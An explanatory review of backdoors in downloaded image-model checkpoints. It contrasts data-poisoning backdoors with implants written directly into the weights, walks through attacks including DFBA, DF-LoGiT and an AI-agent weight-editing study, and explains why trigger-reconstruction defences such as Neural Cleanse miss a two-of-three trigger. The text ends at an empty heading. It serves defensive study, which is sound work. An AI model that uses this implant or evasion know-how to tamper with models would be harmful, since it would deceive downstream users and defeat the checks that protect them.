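# Backdoor defences for released model checkpoints, and whether they detect implants written directly into the weights

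## What is a backdoored checkpoint, and what can someone who downloads it check?

A checkpoint is a file of trained weights that a publisher releases for others to download. The weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and there are often millions or billions of them. Anyone who has the file and a description of the network's layout can run the model. A backdoored checkpoint behaves normally unless an input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger, which makes the model give an answer that an attacker chose in advance. For an image classifier, which sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, that answer is usually a single label, called the target class.

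The idea goes back to *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), which observed that many people outsource the training of a network or start from one that somebody else trained. It showed that such a network can match the state of the art on its user's own test images while misbehaving on inputs the attacker chooses. One example was a street-sign classifier that classified a stop sign as a speed limit when it had a special sticker on it. Starting from other people's weights is now common. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face (2026) counted more than two million public models and 13 million users in 2025, and theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026) reports 2.96 million public model repositories by August 2026.

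### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers describe a backdoor with two numbers, clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the full trigger. If a trigger has several parts, an image with only one of them should still get its correct label. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to that class.

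Suppose a classifier has ten classes and is tested on 1,000 images of each. It labels 9,250 of the 10,000 images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 92.5%. When the trigger is added to the 9,000 images outside the target class, the model assigns 8,100 of them to that class, so the attack success rate is 90%. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines this rate, as here, without the target class's own images. A model with the same accuracy but no backdoor, and with its mistakes spread evenly, would assign about 75 of the 9,000 images to the target class, or 0.8%. If the target class's own images were included, this model's rate would be 10%.

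These figures are close to real ones. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. With as few as 250 corrupted training images, the networks were as accurate as a clean network (92–93%) and gave the attacker's label to nearly 90% of triggered test images.

Someone who downloads a checkpoint can measure its clean accuracy, but this reveals almost nothing about backdoors. They can't measure the attack success rate without the trigger, and guessing the trigger is generally hopeless. Even a 3×3 patch of black and white pixels, placed anywhere on a 224×224-pixel picture, allows about 25 million combinations of pattern and position. Guo and colleagues describe triggers that aren't patches. Some blend a faint pattern into the picture, and others warp it too slightly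 for a person to notice.

### Three ways in

The most familiar way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker adds examples that carry the trigger to a training set, usually labelled with the target class, and an honest trainer unknowingly trains the network on that set. In the second method, the attacker is the trainer or has taken over the training process, and can also choose the settings and the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. In both cases the network usually learns the backdoor from examples that carry the trigger. A backdoor learned this way is a poisoning backdoor.

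In the third route, the attacker directly changes the weights of a finished model, without taking part in its training. The result is a weight-level implant. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) places this route in the distribution of a model, so the publisher may be honest and the training records may show no tampering.

The distinction between learned and edited backdoors is not always clear in the literature. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, has a separate category for "model poisoning", the direct modification of a trained model, but its first example is an attack that retrains a finished network on triggered data. Under the definitions used here, that is a poisoning backdoor, because the network learned it from examples.

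Researchers paid little attention to weight edits for some time. Guo and colleagues mention attacks that change the weights directly but exclude them from their review, citing a lack of flexibility and "limited interest". That judgement no longer holds, since Yu and colleagues cite an attack that needs no data and puts a backdoor into a 200-class model in 73.3 milliseconds. Malicious code in the file and altered architectures are separate problems and need their own defences. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) explain in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* that, in an altered architecture, an extra branch of the network carries the backdoor and can survive complete retraining.

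### What a defender may hold

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) distinguishes a training-time defender, who has the data and runs the training, from a post-training defender, who receives a finished model with its parameters. Someone who downloads a checkpoint is a post-training defender, and what they can do depends on what they have besides the model.

A defender can check whether the checkpoint contains a backdoor before anyone relies on it, or check each input as it arrives and refuse to act on images that contain the trigger. A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it, which Guo and colleagues call acting preemptively. The defender prunes or retrains every suspect model as a precaution, keeping the change small so that performance does not drop.

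| The defender holds | Judge the model | Judge an input | Remove a backdoor without finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | Yes, from the stored numbers or by running the model on random noise | No, there is nothing to judge | Possible, but with no images on which to measure lost accuracy |
| The weights and some clean images | Yes, with a wider choice of methods | Not yet, though the images give a baseline for normal inputs | Yes, by pruning or retraining and then checking clean accuracy |
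| The weights and a reference copy | Yes, by comparing the two | Yes, once inputs arrive, by comparing the two models' answers | Yes, by using the copy instead, if it does the same job |
| The weights and the live inputs | Only indirectly, if suspicious inputs keep turning up | Yes | In part: altering every image can spoil the trigger, but the backdoor stays in the weights |

In *SoK*, a review of 183 published defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call it a standard assumption that the defender has a trusted set of clean images as well as the checkpoint. They object to methods that require clean images from the original training set, which users of a public repository will rarely have, and suggest that images of the same general kind are a fairer requirement. A downloader can often collect a few hundred such images. But if the model was built for a hospital's scans or a company's private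 photographs, the defender may have only the weights.

A reference copy is a version of the same model that the defender has reason to trust. It is the most informative item on the list and often the hardest to get. The conclusions a defender can draw from it depend on whether it is an exact earlier download, a signed release or the base model from before fine-tuning, because each relates differently to the suspect file.

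A filter on live inputs cannot catch the trigger until the attacker uses it, and must then work fast. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where a detector that delays the classifier is itself a hazard.

### Why filtering the training data is no help

Two of the best-known early defences look for poisoned examples in the training set. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a network on the untrusted training set, run every training example back through it and record the activations (output values) of its last hidden layer. For each label, they then compress the activations to fewer dimensions and split them into two clusters. They reason that a backdoored network labels both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit", but for different reasons, so the activations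 should differ. In their experiments, poisoned examples fell into a different cluster from the legitimate ones more than 99% of the time. Clean classes tended to split into roughly equal halves, so an unusually small cluster suggests poisoning.

Tran and colleagues search for the same minority with a different calculation, which they call spectral signatures. For each label they take the network's internal representation R(x) of every training image x, subtract the average R̄ for that label, and find the direction v along which the results vary most. Each image then gets an outlier score:

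score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

The defender estimates the maximum number of images the attacker could have added, deletes 1.5 times that many, starting with the highest-scoring images, and retrains the network from scratch. On CIFAR-10, this brought the misclassification rate for triggered images to within 1% of the rate for a network trained without poisoned data.

Both methods clean a training set, and the defender then trains a new model on it. A downloader has no training set to clean. Substituting a few hundred clean images does not help, because the methods look for a group of triggered examples and clean images include none. The clustering step always returns two clusters, so it would still do so here, but they would be meaningless. Abad and colleagues make the same point about pre-trained models in general, because the malicious data may exist but the downloader cannot access it.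 By their count, about a third of published defences act during training, so a downloader cannot use them.

A downloader who fine-tunes the model, training it further on new data, can filter that data. Filtering helps protect against poisoned examples in the new data, but it doesn't remove a backdoor already in the downloaded weights.

Neither method can detect a backdoor written directly into the weights, because there are no poisoned training examples to find. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can tamper with training examples but not with the training process or the final model, and Tran and colleagues assume that the user does the training. If somebody edits the weights after training, the publisher could run both methods on the complete original training set and find it clean, yet the released checkpoint would still have a backdoor. Any evidence has to come from the weights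 or the model's behaviour.

### From patches to label in a vision transformer

Looking for that evidence inside a model requires some idea of its parts. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), an image model that cuts a picture into patches and relates them through attention, a mechanism borrowed from language models. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) presents a convenient example, DeiT-S. This fairly small ViT has 22 million weights and sorts pictures into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection.

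Suppose the picture shows a dog and measures 224×224 pixels. The model cuts it into a 14×14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels square. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch amounts to 768 numbers, which an initial set of weights converts into a list of 384 numbers called a token. The model adds a learned code for the patch's position to each token, because attention alone ignores order. It also inserts one extra token, the [CLS] token, which starts out the same for every picture. So 197 tokens enter the first of twelve layers.

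Each layer begins with attention. From every token the layer computes three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, the formula is

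Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query, 64 in DeiT-S. The exponential in softmax makes the weighting steep. If one patch has a score of 6 after the division by √d and the other 196 tokens have 0, that patch receives e⁶ / (e⁶ + 196), or about 67% of the weight. A single patch with part of the dog's ear in it can thus dominate the result. DeiT-S runs six of these calculations side by side in every layer, each with its own weights. They are the attention heads, and one further set of weights combines their outputs into a list of 384 numbers again.

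The layer adds this result to the token's earlier state and does not overwrite it. That addition is the residual connection. Next comes the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which handles each token separately: it expands the 384 numbers to 1,536, passes them through a non-linear function and shrinks them back to 384, and a second residual connection adds the outcome to the token. With z for the tokens and "norm" for a step that rescales them, one layer is

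z′ = z + Attention(norm(z)), and then z″ = z′ + MLP(norm(z′))

Because every step is an addition, whatever an early layer adds to a token stays in the final sum unless a later layer cancels it.

After the twelfth layer, the model discards the patch tokens and keeps only the [CLS] token. Attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens, so any information about the dog, or about a trigger in the corner of the picture, must have reached the [CLS] token through attention. (Some vision transformers average the patch tokens instead, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues found works about as well.) The last layer, the classifier head, has 384 weights w and one constant, the bias b, for each class. It computes the class's score as w · f + b, where f is the list of numbers in the final [CLS] token. The class with the highest score becomes the label, here "dog". A backdoor of any origin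 has to give the target class the highest score when the trigger is present, either by changing f in the earlier layers or by using values of w and b that give that class a high score for the f the trigger produces.

Given the dimensions above, the MLP blocks of DeiT-S hold about 64% of its weights, the attention heads with their combining step about 32%, and the classifier head less than 2%. Scanning only the head is therefore quick, but it leaves about 98% of the weights unexamined.

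## How does an implant written into the weights differ from one learned from poisoned data?

A poisoning backdoor is a by-product of ordinary training. Guo and colleagues write the quantity that training reduces as a sum with two parts:

Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(x̃), ỹ)

The first part sums the loss L over clean examples x with their correct labels y, and the second sums it over poisoned examples x̃ with their labels ỹ. The attacker supplies the examples but doesn't choose which weights will hold the backdoor. That depends on gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the total loss. The result can include side effects the attacker didn't intend.

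An attacker who edits a finished model chooses the weights directly, without minimising a training loss. The implant therefore need not have the side effects that minimising a loss can produce, and the attacker can avoid changes that a known defence would detect. This matters to a downloader because many defences work by detecting those side effects.

### What "data-free" attacks really use

The move from learned backdoors to edited ones was gradual. The label "data-free" does not reliably show where an attack falls between the two, because it often means only that the attacker lacks the original training set.

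In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) added backdoors to finished models without having their training data. They generated substitute inputs from each model and retrained part of the network on them, with and without a trigger. For a face-recognition model, most of the substitute pictures looked nothing like the people they represented, but they preserved the model's normal behaviour well enough. Across five networks, for tasks from speech recognition to driving, test errors rose by 2.35% on average, and 96.58% of triggered inputs from the original data produced the attacker's answer. Although the attacker tampers with a finished file, the network still learns the backdoor from triggered examples, so it is a poisoning backdoor under the definitions used here.

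Liu and colleagues argued that light further training would not add a backdoor, because small weight changes could not override the model's existing behaviour. Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, found that small changes can be enough. They capped how far any single weight could move and used gradient descent to search for changes within that cap that add a backdoor and keep the original predictions. This is still a form of learning, since the search needs inputs to compute its loss.

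In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) implanted backdoors without training. They changed weights directly to build a path from the trigger to the target class, using neurons that the model could lose without becoming less accurate. On four image tasks, the attack success rate was at least 96% and the accuracy loss about 3 points or less. The method still needed data. Hong and colleagues used 50 to 250 images, partly to find these neurons, though images similar to the training set, such as ones from the internet, would do. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, 50 images were enough for a 100% success rate, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 to get comparable results.

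*Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes DFBA, an attack that needs no images at all. DFBA takes one neuron from each layer except the last and turns these neurons into a chain that responds to the trigger and almost never to a clean image. It reached 100% attack success in all ten combinations of dataset and network tested. Without images, an attacker can't measure which neurons matter least to the model's accuracy, so DFBA picks them largely at random. Cao and colleagues suspect that this is why the accuracy loss was larger on ImageNet (2.6 to 2.7 points) than on the simpler datasets (under one point).

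Cao and colleagues left transformers to future work. *DF-LoGiT* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, ICML 2026) attacks vision transformers without real, substitute or synthetic data, without optimisation or fine-tuning, and without changing the architecture. According to Shen and colleagues, no earlier attack on a vision transformer had met all these conditions. They write that *DBIA* (2021) relied on substitute or synthetic data and that *Backdoor in Seconds* (2024) added components to the model.

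Other authors use the label "data-free" more loosely:

- Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, report nearly 100% attack success. Cao and colleagues point out that the method fine-tunes the model on a substitute dataset, and that it needs over five minutes for a network that DFBA edits in less than a tenth of a second.
- *DFB* (2023) describes a poisoning attack for which the attacker must know the class labels but needs none of the existing training images.
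- Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks*, fine-tune a model without its training data so that it misclassifies a chosen kind of unaltered input. There isn't even a trigger.

Some newer attacks that edit weights directly still use data. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) present the Sparse Backdoor, which uses sample images and an optimised trigger. It alters the fully connected layers at the end of an image classifier and covers the changes with random noise. They prove, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, that no efficient test can reliably detect the changes. The attack lowers the model's accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 points.

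In *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), AI agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 edited the weights of vision-language models, which take a picture and a text prompt and answer in text, to give them backdoors. The agents were told not to use training or gradient descent. They changed as few as 0.0003% of a model's weights, at a cost of less than $30 per model, and the attack success rate on content moderation was 93% to 100%. The method still used data, because each agent had a small calibration set of images to experiment on and could send candidate edits to a server that scored them on images hidden from the agent. A typical run needed a few thousand passes through the model, which takes far less compute than training.

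| Attack | Images used | How the weights change | Type, as defined here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Synthetic, generated from the model | Retraining | Poisoning backdoor |
| Lv and colleagues | A substitute dataset | Fine-tuning | Poisoning backdoor |
| Hong and colleagues | 50 to 250 real images | Direct edits | Weight-level implant |
| Sparse Backdoor | Sample images | Direct edits, with an optimised trigger | Weight-level implant |
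| TrojanMaxxing | A small calibration set, plus scores on hidden images | Direct edits by an AI agent | Weight-level implant |
| DFBA | None | Direct edits | Data-free implant |
| DF-LoGiT | None | Direct edits | Data-free implant |

For a defender, the amount of data an attack requires mainly determines who could have carried it out. Anyone who can download a checkpoint can write a data-free implant into it, even if the model was trained on hospital scans that nobody outside the hospital has seen.

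### Why DFBA fails in a vision transformer

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so each early neuron responds to only a small region. A trigger in the corner produces a strong signal at that position, and DFBA's chain of neurons carries the signal to the output.

Shen and colleagues tried the same approach on DeiT-Small (called DeiT-S above). The model's accuracy fell from 79.83% to 2.12%, and the attack success rate was 0%.

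The failed attack and the lost accuracy have different causes. The attack failed because attention never properly carried the trigger's signal to the [CLS] token. If attention were spread evenly over all 197 tokens, a patch with the trigger would contribute about 0.5% of the average. Shen and colleagues measured how well the [CLS] token's state separated triggered pictures from clean ones after each layer, using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered picture scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC stayed near 0.5, which is no better than chance.

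The accuracy collapsed because a vision transformer has no equivalent of DFBA's isolated chain. Each of the 384 numbers in the [CLS] token is a running sum that later layers read and add to. The transferred attack reserved one of these numbers for its signal and amplified it in every layer. But that number also carried information about ordinary pictures, so the edit distorted their classification.

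Shen and colleagues had an interest in DFBA's failure, since they were proposing a rival method. But they chose the starting neuron by a rule meant to favour DFBA, and they saw the same outcome with several other neurons and a range of strengths. Their result rules out a direct translation of DFBA to vision transformers, but these models are still vulnerable to data-free edits because DF-LoGiT solves both problems.

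### How DF-LoGiT works

DF-LoGiT does four things, spread across the depth of the network:

1. **Detection.** In the first layer, a few attention heads respond strongly to particular patterns in the picture, so that the [CLS] token takes in evidence of them before it can be diluted.
2. **Storage.** One neuron in the same layer's MLP block combines the evidence. If enough patterns are present, it sets a flag, which is simply a high value in one of the [CLS] token's numbers.
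3. **Protection.** The middle layers add almost nothing to that number. The residual connection therefore carries it forward nearly unchanged, while attention goes on mixing everything else.
4. **Output.** In the last layer, another MLP neuron reads the flag. If it is set, the neuron shifts the [CLS] token's state in the direction that raises the target class's score.

DF-LoGiT changes f, the final [CLS] state, in the class score w · f + b. It leaves the classifier head (w and b) unchanged, so a scan of the head would find only original weights. It does edit all twelve layers, but changes very few weights in each.

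With a single pattern as the trigger, the attack success rate on ImageNet was 99.85% for DeiT-Tiny and 100% for both DeiT-Small and the larger ViT-B. Accuracy fell by 1.20 points for DeiT-Tiny, 0.47 for DeiT-Small and 1.32 for ViT-B. Each edit took less than four milliseconds.

Shen and colleagues also tested a co-occurrence trigger on DeiT-Small, in which any two of three patterns activate the backdoor. The success rate averaged 98.72% across the three possible pairs and the case with all three patterns, and was 95.10% for the weakest pair. Clean accuracy, which here includes pictures with just one pattern, averaged 78.23%, a loss of 1.60 points. They attribute the extra loss on one-pattern pictures to the patch covering part of the image, because only 0.26% of these pictures were classified as the target class.

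Even on pictures without any pattern, the edited model wrongly assigned 0.18% to the target class, "goldfish", compared with a reported 0.00% for the original. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 pictures, 50 of them goldfish, so this rate would produce about 90 false goldfish. Someone who counted the model's answers by class over the whole set might notice the excess, although clean models also favour some classes. In a sample of 500 pictures, the expected number of false goldfish is about one.

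Shen and colleagues then disabled the four functions one at a time. Disabling either the combining neuron or the final shift cut the success rate for pairs of patterns to 0.01% or less and slightly raised clean accuracy. Without protection in the middle layers, pairs of patterns still worked 67.95% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.28% and the model assigned 32.01% of harmless pictures to the target class. Protection therefore matters more for hiding the backdoor than for making it work. The results suggest that a defender could disable the implant by removing a single neuron, without reducing accuracy. That neuron would be hard to find, because DeiT-Small has more than 18,000 neurons in its MLP blocks.

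The evidence for the co-occurrence version comes from one model. The attack succeeded nearly as often with a second target class, so the result does not depend on using goldfish as the target.

### Which traces remain

Hong and colleagues describe a trade-off in editing weights. Further training or a little random noise can easily erase small changes spread over many weights, while large changes to a few weights are harder to erase but may stand out as extreme values. They therefore aimed to change relatively few weights by a substantial amount while keeping them within the range already found in each layer.

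Hong and colleagues then compared their edited models with poisoned ones that had the same triggers. In one comparison, they used a search method from earlier work to find accidental triggers, patterns that activate the backdoor even though the attacker never chose them, and tested these on other pictures. In fully connected networks, the patterns recovered from poisoned models worked 44% to 97% of the time, and those from edited models 13% to 19%. In convolutional networks the gap was smaller, and on CIFAR-10 it almost vanished, with 14% to 18% for poisoned models and 15% to 16% for edited ones.

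Another comparison used adversarial examples, which are pictures changed slightly to make a model fail. Poisoned models tended to misclassify them as the target class, which could reveal the backdoor. The edited models showed no such bias and also classified more of the pictures correctly. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network with an edited backdoor got about 62% right, compared with 15% for a poisoned one.

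Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the loss. Training on many triggered examples creates a broad region of inputs that lead to the target class, which a step-by-step search tends to find. Editing the weights directly can create a region so narrow that the search misses it. Their measurements of the loss's curvature fit this explanation in most cases, but for one trigger on house-number images, the curvature was about the same in both kinds of model.

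For DFBA, Cao and colleagues prove a stronger statement. Let g be the edited model and h the original model with the chain's neurons removed. For any input x that does not activate the chain,

g(x) = h(x)

A defender who never activates the chain is therefore testing a clean model that lacks a few neurons. The proof assumes ReLU, an activation function that outputs exactly zero for negative inputs. Vision transformers usually use GELU, a smoother function that lets a little of the signal through, so the argument would hold only approximately for them.

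These comparisons come mostly from small networks, and the attackers designed their edits to avoid known traces. They show only that some edits can avoid those traces. The table applies these results to the signs that defences most often look for.

| Trace | Why poisoning tends to leave it | Must an edit leave it? |
|---|---|---|
| A small universal trigger that a search can find | Many different training pictures pair the same pattern with the target class, so the network learns a shortcut that works on almost any input, sometimes with accidental variants | No. A working trigger must exist, but ordinary pictures need not give a search any hint of it. With a co-occurrence trigger, one pattern alone does almost nothing |
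| Neurons idle on clean inputs | The network can assign the trigger to neurons that clean examples barely use | No. Basic DFBA leaves idle neurons, and the agents in TrojanMaxxing often reused them, but DF-LoGiT's two key neurons are among the most active in their layers on clean pictures |
| Enlarged weights in the classifier head | Training strengthens the links from trigger-sensitive neurons to the target class, as in the retraining by Liu and colleagues | No. DFBA and the handcrafted attack change the last layer, but DF-LoGiT leaves it alone and alters the [CLS] state |
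| Unstable predictions when parts of the picture are hidden | The label depends on one learned pattern, and hiding that pattern restores the correct answer | In part. Any backdoor stops working once enough of the trigger is hidden, but a two-of-three trigger with all three patterns present can lose one |
| Odd weight statistics | Training may push many weights towards the target class, though the effect can be faint: Hong and colleagues found similar bell-shaped distributions in clean and poisoned models | Not in the overall distribution. Finer traces may remain, such as exact zeros in basic DFBA and duplicated rows or columns in DF-LoGiT's middle layers |

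## Can reconstructing the trigger expose an implant?

A backdoored checkpoint has to respond to its trigger, and anyone who downloads it has the weights that produce the response. Trigger reconstruction uses those weights to search, by optimisation, for a small input change that sends any input to one class. If the defender finds such a change, they treat the model as suspect. The search also needs some clean images, but it doesn't need the training data or any knowledge of how the backdoor got into the model, so in principle it should work as well on a weight-level implant as on a poisoning backdoor. But the search moves in small steps, and it succeeds only if those steps lead from an ordinary image to the trigger.

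### How Neural Cleanse works

Most of these methods descend from one that appeared in 2019. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, started from the question of how much of a picture has to change before the model gives a particular label. In a clean model, turning pictures of every other class into "goldfish" should take a large change. In a model with a goldfish backdoor, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works is no larger than the trigger. The target class should therefore be unusually easy to reach. The method has three steps:

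1. The defender picks a class t and assumes that it is the target. The search then adjusts a mask m and a pattern p until the pattern, pasted through the mask, turns clean pictures into class t while covering as little of each picture as possible.
2. The defender repeats the search for every class, which gives one candidate trigger per class.
3. The defender compares the sizes of the masks and flags any class whose mask is abnormally small.

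The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. At 0 the pixel stays as it was, and at 1 the pattern replaces it completely. A picture x with the candidate trigger is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

and the search minimises, over a set of clean pictures,

L(f(x′), t) + λ|m|

The first term is the loss, which is low when the model assigns x′ to class t. The second term penalises size, where |m| is the sum of the mask's values and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the candidate keeps working on more than 99% of the pictures.

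To decide what counts as abnormally small, they use the median absolute deviation (MAD). The defender takes the median mask size, measures how far each class's mask is from it, and takes the median of those distances. The score of a class is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a bell curve. Suppose the median mask size is 100, the MAD is 10, and one class has a mask of size 40. Its score is 60 / 14.826, or about 4.05, which is above the usual threshold of 2. With these numbers the method would flag any mask smaller than about 70. A mask of size 160 would also score 4.05, but the method only flags unusually small ones.

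Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They had poisoned four themselves, and the other two were the face-recognition models that Liu and colleagues had retrained. All six scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. The reconstructed triggers worked on more than 97.5% of pictures.

The two retrained models are the most informative about implants. Their real triggers had mask sizes of 3,481 and 3,598, but the reconstructed ones had sizes of only 311 and 574 and appeared in a different part of the image. According to Wang, Yao and colleagues, the retraining had also disturbed other neurons, so a wider range of patterns could set off the backdoor. The search had found unintended triggers of this kind, which an attacker who edits the weights directly may not leave.

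Neural Cleanse can miss backdoors even when they come from poisoned training data rather than direct editing of the weights. On a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes, the target class no longer stood out once the trigger was larger than 14×14 pixels in a 32×32 picture, about 19% of the area. The scores also became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 classes had their own backdoor. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a poisoning attack that hides its trigger in the picture's colour channels. On CIFAR-10, one version's top score was 0.81, lower than the clean model's 1.32 in the same comparison.

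Computing time is a further obstacle for models with many classes. Reconstructing triggers for a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, and Wang, Yao and colleagues estimate that more complex models could take up to 17 days. Stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones cut the total for the face-recognition model to 1.3 hours.

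### Triggers that are not patches

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern covering a small part of the picture. A trigger that slightly warps the whole picture or applies a colour filter changes nearly every pixel, and changes them differently in each picture, so no small, fixed pattern can reproduce it.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, moved the search inside the model. Their method, FeatureRE, splits the network in two, usually at the last convolutional layer. The first part turns a picture into features, and the second turns the features into a label. They observed that a trigger tends to push a few features to nearly constant values, and that the model then answers with the target class whatever the other features are. FeatureRE therefore looks for a mask over the features. With a for the features of a clean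 picture, v for the values that the trigger imposes and B for the second part of the network, it minimises

L(B((1 − m) · a + m · v), t)

The mask may cover about 5% of the features, so in a layer that outputs 512 numbers, it can fix about 25. At the same time, FeatureRE trains a small network to alter images so that they have these feature values but still look like the originals. Without the requirement to resemble the originals, the search could settle on feature values that no realistic image produces.

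FeatureRE also judges each class separately, flagging it if the reconstructed trigger works more than 80% of the time, whereas Neural Cleanse compares the classes with one another. In its paper's tests, FeatureRE judged 93% of models correctly on average. Against one CIFAR-10 attack whose trigger differs from picture to picture, it judged 95% correctly, compared with 50% to 58% for four earlier methods. An attacker who controlled the training and knew about the defence reduced FeatureRE's detection accuracy to 65%, but the backdoored model's accuracy on clean inputs fell to 87.36%, compared with 94.34% for an ordinary poisoned model.

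UNICORN, which Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, presented a year later, keeps the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but lets the search choose the space in which to apply them. If φ converts a picture into some other representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back, a triggered picture is

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · p)

When φ leaves the picture unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. UNICORN learns φ and its inverse with two neural networks, and requires that the result resemble the original picture. It also borrows FeatureRE's idea that the trigger's features alone should determine the label. On one network, the reconstructed triggers worked 94.25% of the time with this last requirement and 64.56% without it.

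UNICORN's triggers worked 95.60% of the time on average across eight attacks and nine network designs. Neural Cleanse did almost as well on patches (92.40% against UNICORN's 99.61% on one CIFAR-10 network), but reached only 55.83% on a trigger that reduces the picture's colour precision, where UNICORN reached 99.33%. The researchers knew these models were backdoored, so the figures measure how well a search finds triggers. A search with more freedom may also find triggers in clean models.

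Both newer methods used ten clean pictures per class, and FeatureRE's accuracy fell markedly with fewer. At that rate, a ten-class model takes only 100 labelled pictures, but ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, takes 10,000, far more than the few hundred a downloader can easily collect.

### Why a co-occurrence trigger gives the search little to follow

All three methods rely on gradient descent, so they need a partly correct trigger to work slightly better than no trigger. In poisoned models, it often does. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research programme on backdoors, summarises a study called GRASP that explains why. The output of a backdoored model often changes slowly near a triggered input, so an approximate trigger works almost as well as the exact one, and a gradient-based search can find the trigger more easily.

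A trigger that needs any two of three patterns removes most of this help. If the search happens to paint one pattern correctly, the backdoor stays off and the loss hardly changes, but the mask covers more pixels, so the penalty rises. The combined value that the search is minimising is then higher than for a blank mask, and the next steps will tend to erase the pattern. The loss drops only when a second pattern is also nearly complete.

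Trying pairs at random doesn't solve this, because DeiT-Small divides a picture into 196 patches, which gives 19,110 pairs of positions even before the defender tries different colours. Wang, Yao and colleagues did test several triggers at once, but any one of their nine white squares could activate the backdoor on its own. Each run of Neural Cleanse found one square, and three rounds of finding and patching brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

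The trigger of an edited backdoor could also be hard to reconstruct when it is a single pattern. If the backdoor switched on abruptly, the search would have little to guide it until the pattern was nearly complete. Only a test of both single-pattern and two-pattern backdoors can show how much harder the search becomes when two patterns must appear together.

### Neural Cleanse on a DF-LoGiT checkpoint

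Shen and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on one edited checkpoint, a DeiT-Small with the two-of-three trigger. To save time, they scanned 100 of the 1,000 classes and made sure to include the real target, "goldfish". A defender who doesn't know the target can't do that, and a random choice of 100 classes would include it one time in ten.

With the standard objective, the search produced very large masks. The five classes ranked most suspicious had masks covering 52.6% to 52.9% of the picture, and goldfish was not among them. Their triggers worked at least 99.89% of the time, and nearly every other class that Shen and colleagues scanned also had a trigger that almost always worked. When every class has a huge trigger of about the same size, comparing sizes does not help identify the target.

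Shen and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their claim that the co-occurrence condition causes this collapse. Changing half of an image is probably enough to make an ordinary classifier give almost any answer, so these triggers may have nothing to do with the backdoor. They also report results for only one value of λ, 0.01, whereas the original method adjusts λ during optimisation. With success rates this close to 100%, they could have raised the penalty to force the masks to shrink. And they give no result for the unedited checkpoint, which might well have produced equally large masks under the same settings.

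Their second test is more useful. They capped the mask at 2% of the picture, which leaves enough room for the real trigger, since all three patterns together cover about 1.5% and any two of them about 1%. This time the most suspicious class was "pencil sharpener", with a score of 3.05. Its reconstructed trigger worked 0.03% of the time, and the one for goldfish worked 0.00% of the time. The search missed a small goldfish trigger that certainly existed, since the attackers had put it there.

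The score of 3.05 is above the threshold, so a defender relying on the score alone would have called this checkpoint backdoored, and would have been right by accident. The five smallest masks covered between 1.84% and 1.88% of the picture, close to the cap, and each of their triggers worked less than 0.4% of the time. Neural Cleanse is meant to compare the sizes of triggers that work, but here it compared triggers that failed. A careful defender would have recorded that the search found no working trigger.

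These results cover only one checkpoint and one kind of trigger. Shen and colleagues tested defences only on the two-of-three version. They had also built a single-pattern version for three different models, but did not report how Neural Cleanse performs against it. The search missed this implant, but the test does not show whether the second pattern, the abrupt switch or the search settings were responsible. The test also did not include FeatureRE or UNICORN.

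### Results on other implants

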